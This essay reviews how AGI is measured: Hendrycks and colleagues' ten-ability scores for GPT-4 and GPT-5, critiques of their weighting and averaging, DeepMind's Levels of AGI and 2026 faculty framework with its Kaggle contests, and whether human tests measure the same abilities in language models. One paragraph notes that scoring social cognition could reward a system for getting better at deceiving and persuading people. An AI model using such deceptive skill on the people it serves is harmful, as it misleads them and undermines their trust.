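Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory to machines. Compared with McGrew's list of 16, theirs merges general with specialist knowledge and combines three kinds of speed. It splits long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving old information, as some recent versions of the theory also do. It leaves out smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements and physical coordination, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system that can't tie a shoelace could therefore score 100%. Hassabis would presumably not call such a system AGI, because his definition includes the bodily control of elite athletes.

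They also add a few things that people can't do unaided. One task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, for which a person would need a camera or animation software. The authors acknowledge that people often need tools to produce complicated pictures, but they think turning ideas into images has become a critical part of general intelligence. Generating images and video is worth 3% of the total.

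The table gives a sample task for each ability and the points, out of ten, that each model received.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the rate at which a growing circle's area changes | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
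| Working memory | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick learned two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the direction of an arrow as soon as it appears | 3 | 3 |
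| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

### How the grading works

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and leave a human grader to decide whether a system can do it, instead of setting a fixed list of questions. For many tasks they also name an existing benchmark or exam and a pass mark. For example, a system can earn full marks for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, provided the grader checks that it hasn't memorised the answers, which can be done by rephrasing the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues generally treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, since no dataset covers everything a task involves.

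This lets graders switch to a better benchmark, without changing the definition, when an old one becomes saturated or its answers leak into training data. But two graders may give the same system different totals. The paper accepts this and suggests that anyone can publish an estimate and let readers decide whether the grading was reasonable. It gives no figure for how closely independent graders agree, so it is hard to know whether a difference of three or four points means anything. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the results, because 4% of the total depends on two private sets of Raven's progressive matrices.

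The rules for awarding points vary from task to task. A system earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in any two of the three Advanced Placement subjects of physics, chemistry and biology, whose exams American high-school students take. The rule for visual reasoning is much stricter. To earn its two points, a system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read the hands of a clock, and it gets none if it falls short on any of them. A system gets four points if it hallucinates, meaning that it makes false statements with apparent confidence, on fewer than 5% of the questions in a benchmark of short factual questions, and none otherwise.

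A zero can therefore mean that a system has no ability at all, or that it narrowly missed a demanding pass mark.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A perfect score would require competition-level geometry and multivariable calculus, which many graduates never learned or have forgotten. In the paper, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the exam, not just anyone with a degree. The paper reports no score for an actual person.

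### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 scores 57%, 30 points higher than GPT-4's 27%. Reasoning accounts for seven of those points, mathematics for six, reading and writing for four and general knowledge for one. The other 12 come from hearing, vision and working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unable to process images or sound, so it could not attempt many of these tasks. Much of the progress thus comes from adding image and sound processing to a text system, which broadens its abilities but is different from improving its reasoning.

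In auditory processing, GPT-5 gets all four points for transcribing speech and two of the three for its voice, but none for judging rhythm or music or for distinguishing the sounds within words. In visual processing, it gets half the points for perception and two of the three for generating images and video, but none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complicated scene.

Both models get full marks for the speed of reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and zero for the other seven kinds of speed, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 loses marks because many of the tasks involve images or sound, which it processes slowly, and because any time it spends "thinking" before an easy answer counts against it.

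Neither model gets any points for avoiding hallucinations. A system asked about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, for example, should reply that he never fought there.

### Why both models get zero for long-term memory

Every test of long-term memory storage involves at least two sessions. In the first, a tester gives the system something to learn, such as an invented cipher, a 3,000-word short story, or the names and hobbies of several fictional people. The tester asks questions about it in a new session, usually after what Hendrycks and colleagues call "48 hours' worth of experiences", with tools such as internet search switched off. Some tasks last longer. For example, a user might ask the system to use the Oxford comma, and the tester would check a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. Linking pieces of information is worth four points, remembering the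 gist of stories and events three, and exact recall three.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 fail because of how language models store information. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything new goes into the context window, which holds the text of the current session. A model may read a story on Monday and answer every question about it correctly, but if the tester starts a new session on Wednesday, the model no longer has access to the story. Remembering something within a session counts as working memory, for which both models get full marks when the material is text.

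Developers can work around this weakness, for example by feeding old conversations back into the context window, but the authors think such methods disguise it. They would prefer something like an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

However, the rules forbid "external tools" and don't specify whether these include the facts that chatbots such as ChatGPT can save about a user between sessions. A lenient grader might give a system a point for using those saved facts to remember the Oxford comma, while a strict one would say that the model has learned nothing.

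The authors warn that the total can hide this kind of failure. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% despite having what they call "amnesia". It might give a client excellent legal advice but need a complete briefing on the case again the next morning. They therefore recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total.

### Equal weights

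The total score gives each ability the same weight. In people, skill at solving new problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't do this because the same relationship may not hold in AI systems. They describe equal weighting as agnostic about which abilities matter most, and concede that other weights could be reasonable.

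Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that equal weights amount to a claim that every ability matters equally, so they are not agnostic. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, while one that can't store new memories can never build on its experience. He would give more weight to abilities that are central to human intelligence, which he estimates by combining each ability's loading on g in studies of people with a judgement about which abilities the rest depend on. The loadings would make up between 60% and 90% of the mix, and he would publish the total score for the whole range so that readers could see how much the choice of mix matters.

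As an illustration, Reynolds suggests weights of 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing and retrieving long-term memories, and 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%, which is awkward for his objection that equal weights give too high a score to a system without memory. The score rises because his weights count memory storage for less and the academic subjects in which GPT-5 excels for more.

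Changing the weights would not solve the problem. In a weighted average, a complete failure in one ability can lower the total by no more than that ability's share of the marks. The otherwise perfect amnesiac would score below 50% only if memory storage were worth more than half the exam.

Reynolds's second objection is that an exam given only once can miss changes in performance over time. A system might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, but the exam would record only the 70%. He therefore proposes three further measures. The first repeats the exam under changed conditions, such as after a delay, and checks whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The second tests whether it retains what someone has taught it across sessions, and the third tests whether it makes fewer mistakes when it has several attempts.

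For the first measure, he calculates the correlation r between the original ten scores and the new ones, averages it across conditions, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 with (1 + r)/2. But a correlation reflects only the relative pattern of the scores, so if all ten fell by half, r would still be 1 and the system would look perfectly stable. Graders would also have to publish the new scores. The test of durable learning is more useful because it directly measures the ability that both GPT models lack.

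### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Another solution is to change the formula. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses in a way that does not happen in real minds and machines. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and learning depends on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but they still average the scores.

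Fourati uses a family of formulas called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula above divides by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean. This is the nth root of all n scores multiplied together. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

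GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, each on a scale of 0 to 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. For p = 0.5, the overall score is the square of the average of their square roots. The square roots average about 7.0, which gives a score of 49. The geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the scores together and the score for long-term memory is zero. Every negative exponent also gives zero.

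Since no single exponent is obviously right, Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this coherence measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. He used the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. He also replaced each zero with a tiny constant to avoid calculations with zero, so his results give GPT-5's geometric mean as 16. That figure has little meaning, because a constant a thousand times smaller would have cut it to about 8. With the revised profile and the zero left unchanged, the coherence measure is about 22%.

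Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic than the average by comparing it with scores on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These scores are closer to the results from his measure (24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4) than to the ordinary averages (58% and 27%). But benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are, so scores on an easier set of puzzles might have matched the ordinary average.

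A more serious problem is how much the measure depends on a single point. Suppose a grader gives GPT-5 one of the ten points for long-term memory storage, perhaps for remembering to use the Oxford comma. Its score for that ability rises from 0 to 10 out of 100, and the total changes as follows.

| Formula | GPT-5 as graded | GPT-5 with one memory point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57 | 58 |
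| p = 0.5 | 49 | 54 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 49 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 37 |
| Coherence measure (average from −1 to 1) | 22 | 48 |

One disputable decision more than doubles the coherence measure. Fourati considers it a virtue that modest improvements in the weakest ability produce large gains. That is reasonable if the extra point shows that a system can now remember past events, but less so if it comes from a generous reading of the rules. The problem is worse when Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's score for auditory processing then falls from 60% to almost zero, because it got no points for rhythm, music or the sounds within words. He concludes that Hendrycks and colleagues' scores are inflated. Yet it is hard to believe that a system that transcribes speech as well as a person has almost no ability to process sound, even if its sense of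 rhythm is poor.

These formulas also treat all ten abilities alike, even though some weaknesses matter more than others. A deaf person who scored zero on auditory processing and full marks on everything else would get the same score as the otherwise perfect amnesiac system: 90 by the ordinary average, zero by the geometric mean and about 36 on the coherence measure. (This ignores the few tasks elsewhere in the exam that use sound.) Most people would say that the deaf person has general intelligence, and many would doubt that the amnesiac system does. A good rule would have to distinguish the two, which requires knowing what each ability contributes to the others. Fourati says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the ordinary average as well as his measure.

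### Models released since GPT-5

Nobody appears to have published a full ten-ability profile of a model released in 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on the scores in their paper. Fourati has applied his formula to some later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but he used 17 ordinary benchmarks that don't cover all ten abilities. The labour involved may be part of the reason, since a grader has to show the system whole films, play it rhythms and return days later to test its memory.

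GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so a newer model could raise the total only by improving on the other eight abilities. Of the 43 missing points, ten are for long-term memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, four for hearing, three for reasoning and one for general knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra would probably earn one of the missing reasoning points, the one for adaptation, though this would add only 1% to the total. Graders measure adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The system must sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and it learns only whether each choice was right. The evidence that it would pass comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that Hendrycks and colleagues note is similar to the card test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra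 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that once the best models figure out how a game works, they generally need about as many moves as people do.

The ten points for long-term memory storage are much harder to predict. The consultancy Forrester considers GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, but its article *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* still describes today's models as unable to adapt to a user's preferences over months. This is a general impression, not a test result, but it suggests that even people who think the threshold has been crossed still see the problem. In late 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues named continual learning and hallucinations among the barriers that made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. To measure progress since then, someone would have to decide whether a system may consult its own notes and then run the two-day memory tests on 2026 models.

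## Ranking AI against a sample of people, faculty by faculty

Hendrycks and colleagues grade AI systems against pass marks they chose themselves, so readers can't tell from GPT-5's score of 57% how many people would do better. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to compare AI systems with people directly. They proposed a scale for doing so in 2023, and in March 2026 published a detailed procedure for giving people and machines the same tasks.

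### The Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rate AI systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They modelled their scale on the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles.

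Most of the levels are percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Online workers doing small tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
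| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach at least the 50th percentile of such people on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so classed them as Emerging AGI. Their September 2025 revision of the paper, which predates the models released in 2026, kept that rating, according to Todd's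 *Do we already have AGI?*

Morris and colleagues based the scale on a comparison of nine earlier definitions. They concluded that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person. It doesn't have to be in use, either. The definition should require cognitive tasks, while physical tasks should count in a system's favor but not be required. They think most earlier definitions of AGI correspond roughly to the Competent level, while OpenAI's economic definition is closer to Virtuoso.

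They also suggest that Competent AGI could bring rapid social change. Generality alone might not be enough. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites research on general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

The scale has a large gap near the bottom. A system that performed at the 45th percentile of working accountants, lawyers, programmers and translators would be worth a great deal of money, but it would have the same rating as the ChatGPT of 2023. The scale is even coarser for generality, which has only two values, narrow and general.

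Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They offer a practical way to settle disputes. Critics can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If testers keep adding new tasks and the system keeps passing most of them, any remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter.

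The comparison group is hard to apply consistently. Morris and colleagues define an Expert system as one that outperforms 90% of skilled adults, which for drawing presumably means people who can draw. Yet they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which is a much easier standard to meet.

### Ten faculties

Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe, three of the researchers behind the Levels, also worked on the 2026 framework. To decide which tasks it should include, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind first listed the mind's faculties. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to identify eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which use several basic faculties together.

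| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | Telling apart two people who are talking at once |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Moving a mouse pointer to a button |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
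| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for a set of clues |
| Metacognition | Knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-control and mental flexibility | Suppressing a habit that doesn't suit the goal |
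| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Designing an experiment |
| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding other people and responding appropriately | Working out what someone else believes |

Solving a problem involves understanding it, recalling relevant knowledge, breaking it into smaller goals, planning the steps and carrying them out. A system that plans badly is therefore likely to lose marks for both executive functions and problem solving.

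Burnell and colleagues' list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but gives much more prominence to attention, metacognition and social understanding. It omits speed, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks exam. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car that notices a hazard too late is useless. But a system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection, so they would record speed for tasks in every faculty instead of treating it as a separate faculty.

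Burnell and colleagues count motor control, of either a human body or a robot's moving parts, as part of generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical coordination out. Burnell and colleagues mention touch and smell only briefly because they consider the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour unclear.

Text needs special treatment because people read with their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text directly as data. Burnell and colleagues say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

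The social skills on the list include persuasion and deception, so a system could improve its profile by becoming better at misleading people, and a higher score isn't always desirable. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities could be harmful. They would test what a system can do separately from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Morris and colleagues had also leaned towards testing dangerous abilities, because most of them have good uses too, but only in isolated environments. They worried that a public test of such abilities would give malicious developers something to train for.

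### Designing the tasks

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

1. Each task should target a particular ability. If a test of attention hides an instruction in a long legal contract, a system may fail because it doesn't know the legal terms.
2. The tasks should be held out.
3. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
4. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. Easy ones are worth including because AI systems fail some of them, and very hard ones show where human ability runs out.
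5. The tasks should vary in format, mixing multiple-choice with open questions, text with images, and single questions with long exercises.

The last requirement guards against the effects of test format, which influences people's scores as well as those of AI systems. If every test of reasoning were multiple-choice, a system good at eliminating implausible answers would seem to reason better than it does.

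The requirement to isolate abilities is hard to meet. Almost every test involves reading or listening, and learning is hard to separate from memory. Burnell and colleagues distinguish them by the type of failure. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has failed to learn, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has failed to remember. A tester would have to ask about the correction at least twice, right away and after a delay.

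### Testing people

The next step is to give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions as the AI systems. If the systems see worked examples first, the people must see them too.

Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. The sample is broad because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They exclude children and adults with less schooling because work and daily life draw on knowledge that people usually don't develop fully until adulthood, often through formal education.

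This compromise makes the result depend on where the testers recruit. The share of adults who finish secondary school varies greatly between countries, as does what they learn there. The same answers might therefore place a system above the median in one country and below it in another.

### From scores to a profile

Testers then combine the results into one score per faculty for each person and each AI system. The simplest method is to add up or average the task scores. A more sophisticated one is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. In its simplest form, someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with this probability:

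P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the probability rises to 73%. Because ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, researchers can compare people who answered different questions, which is useful when the full set would take each volunteer days.

Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 430 of 500 people on reasoning, its reasoning is at the 86th percentile. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile. They put very different faculties on a common scale, although scoring 86% on both reasoning and attention means equal rank, not equal ability.

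A single score per faculty can still hide a serious weakness, just as a single score for the whole mind can. Memory, for example, includes both general knowledge and the recollection of particular events. If a typical adult scored 40 out of 100 on general knowledge and 80 on recalling an earlier session, the average would be 60. An AI system that scored 100 on knowledge and only 25 on recall would average 62.5 and beat the typical adult on memory. Publishing the scores for the abilities within each faculty would reveal the weakness.

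Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles, all hypothetical:

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** They say that such a system has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** Such a system is likely to do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** Such a system can match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty.

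Even the third profile would not settle whether a system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues say such a system would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. If one person in a million has some exceptional talent, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including anyone who has it. The sample would almost certainly contain nobody like Einstein, whom Hassabis uses as a standard. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, which would be somewhat stricter, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and one unusually gifted volunteer could change the result.

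All the percentiles are somewhat uncertain. Poor or repetitive tasks make the results less informative, and AI systems may answer the same question differently each time. The size of the human sample also matters. With 400 people, a system whose true rank is the 55th percentile will usually place between the 50th and the 60th. If it had that rank on all ten faculties and the errors were independent, it would fall below the median on at least one of them about a fifth of the time by chance. For reasons like this, Burnell and colleagues want testers to publish the uncertainty around each score.

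### How many people would beat the median on all ten

Scoring above the median on one faculty is common, but doing so on ten at once is rare. Burnell and colleagues don't calculate how rare, though a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

By definition, half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share of people above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

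In reality, scores on different mental tests are correlated. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each of a person's scores then behaves like the sum of two random numbers, g and s. A person's g is the same for all ten faculties, while s is drawn separately for each. Both come from the same bell curve, centred on zero, so a person whose total is above zero is above the median for that faculty.

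The person is above the median on a faculty if g + s is greater than zero, which means s is greater than −g. This is true of all ten faculties when −g is smaller than all ten values of s. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of being above the median on every faculty is 1 in 11.

The table gives the share of people who would pass if the line were at other percentiles.

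| Required on all ten faculties | If the faculties are independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 5th percentile | 60% | About 75% |
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

The true figures depend on how strongly the faculties correlate, which testers would learn from the human sample. But under any plausible assumption, most people would score at or below the median on at least one of the ten faculties.

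The same calculation casts doubt on Burnell and colleagues' statement that a system that passes can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately. But with correlations of 0.5, a system just above the median on all ten faculties would outperform only about 1 person in 11 on every faculty, and about 1 in 11 would outperform it on every faculty. The other 9 in 11 would be better than the system at some things and worse at others.

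The bar combines the population's median scores for memory, planning and the other faculties into a composite person whose abilities are more even than those of nearly anyone alive. By this standard, about ten people in eleven have at least one "significant" weakness, even though they hold jobs, raise children and cope with unfamiliar problems. A person at the 45th percentile for attention is not noticeably impaired, and there is no reason to think an AI system with the same score would be.

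There is a good argument for holding AI to a higher standard than individual people. People's weaknesses differ, so a forgetful manager can rely on an assistant with a good memory. But a developer may deploy copies of one AI system in millions of places, and every copy will have the same weaknesses. If the aim is to know whether a system could do the full range of what people collectively do, it makes sense to require at least ordinary ability in every faculty.

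However, this is different from asking whether a system has general intelligence. Nearly every adult has it, so a rule that most adults fail can't be a minimum requirement. A low floor for every faculty, such as the 5th percentile, would be more sensible, and about three-quarters of people would meet it on all of them. It would still exclude a system with no long-term memory, but not one that is slightly below average at reading faces.

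### Which people to compare AI with

The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of percentile. Todd thinks that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. This supports Morris and colleagues' decision to compare AI with skilled adults.

Translation from Portuguese shows how much a system's rank can depend on who is in the sample. Most adults in Japan can't translate a single Portuguese sentence, so a system that could translate a few simple phrases would rank far above the Japanese median. The same system would rank near the bottom of a group of professional translators.

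In most countries fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system at the 99th percentile of a representative sample on medical knowledge might know less medicine than an ordinary doctor. It would get almost the highest rank in the 2026 framework, but might be rated below Competent at medicine under Morris and colleagues' method.

But skilled adults are a natural comparison group only for tasks that some people learn and others don't. Almost everyone uses memory and attention all day, so it makes sense to compare a system's memory with that of the whole adult population. However, the ten faculties also include specialist subjects. Memory covers legal, medical and financial knowledge, and problem solving covers mathematics and programming. One solution would be to use a representative sample for basic abilities and trained people for specialist ones, and to label each score with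 the comparison group used.

Some definitions set a much higher bar. One listed in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

| Comparison group | Who uses it | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the relevant skill | Morris and colleagues | Shows whether a system is as good as people who can do the task | Doesn't suit abilities that everyone has |
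| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Doesn't require testing any people | The adult is an ideal, so nobody knows how many people would pass |
| A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | Shows where a system ranks in the population | Sets a low bar for specialist subjects |
| The most able people | Hassabis, among others | Leaves little doubt about a system that passes | A sample is unlikely to include them |

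These differences could easily produce contradictory headlines about the same system. A system that knew a little law would be "above the human median" in legal knowledge when compared with educated adults, but below it when compared with practising lawyers.

### The Kaggle competition

Few existing tests were ready for DeepMind's procedure. Burnell and colleagues thought the worst gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. When Google DeepMind launched the framework on 17 March 2026, it also opened a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to design tests for these faculties.

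Each faculty had its own track. Burnell and colleagues announced prizes of $10,000 for the top two entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall, totaling $200,000. Entrants had until 16 April and could try their tests on a range of leading models.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE measures how accurate a model's confidence is, whether the model behaves differently when it is unsure, and whether its confidence and its decisions are connected. A model might correctly estimate a 30% chance of being right and still answer when it should have declined or asked a person. The winners tested eight models from four families on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

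The judging attracted criticism. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News accused another grand-prize entry of being obviously AI-generated. The piece doesn't identify the entry or offer evidence beyond the comments. Even if the accusation is true, the entry could still be a good test. Checking its questions and giving them to people would help show whether it is.

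*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one such test, an entry in the executive-functions track in which models plan employees' shifts. Conventional optimisation software can calculate the best possible schedule, so each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well its schedule compares. The problems have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. The table shows the scores for three of the models.

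| Model | Small problems | Medium problems | Large problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on average, but Claude does better on the large problems, so a tester who used only those would rank Claude higher. The range of difficulty therefore matters when testers combine tasks into a score for a faculty.

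The benchmark compares models with a perfect schedule, which is a clear and objective standard, but DeepMind's procedure requires a comparison with a sample of people. A score of 53.8 on the large problems could be far better or far worse than a typical adult would manage with the same time and tools. To turn it into a percentile, several hundred people would have to fill thousands of slots, and many would probably give up.

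In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. It uses 544 prompts to test reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The aim is to see whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong. Repetition makes a test much stricter, because a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, if each attempt is independent.

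Humanity's First Exam could help with one source of uncertainty in a cognitive profile, the variation between a system's answers, but it doesn't rank systems on the ten faculties. No profile of a real system appears to have been published. The competition covered only five faculties, and a profile also requires private tests for the other five, an independent audit and a large sample of people who have taken all the tests. Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academic researchers on private tests. Until someone also collects the human scores, any claim that a particular AI system is above or below the median adult on all ten faculties will be a guess.

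## Whether a test built for people measures the same ability in a machine

Human scores would show how many people an AI system beats on a test, but not whether the test measures the same ability in people and machines. An employer can learn a lot about an applicant from an hour of puzzles because people who do well on them tend to do well at many other things, but this may not be true of machines.

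The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that users care about a system's score on a mathematics benchmark only because they want to know whether it can do mathematics. They might use it to file their taxes or teach their children.

### Why short tests work on people

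People's scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). If scores follow bell curves and two tests correlate at 0.5, someone above the median on one has a two-in-three chance of being above the median on the other. Several tests together predict better than one. If ten tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and with an eleventh, the average of the ten correlates with the eleventh at 0.67.

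*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that the general factor, g, also predicts job performance, education and health. The choice of tests has little effect on the estimate of g, since estimates from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

A general factor doesn't imply a high level of intelligence, since researchers have found one in mice, dogs and deer. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of correlations rather than to a human level of ability, but by that definition a group of weak chatbots could qualify. Under a cognitive definition, the pattern matters because, if it holds for AI, testers can infer abilities they haven't tested from those they have.

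### Looking for a general factor in AI

Researchers look for such a factor by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical, not cognitive, so using it doesn't require assuming that models think like people.

The early results disagreed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut the sample to 591 because many were near copies of each other. Across 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73. At that average correlation, a model above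 the median on one test has about a 76% chance of being above the median on another.

Ilić and Gignac give reasons to be cautious about this high figure. None of their tests measured spatial ability, and similar tests naturally correlate. Half of the tests were also far longer than people could manage without getting tired, and longer tests give more consistent scores. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

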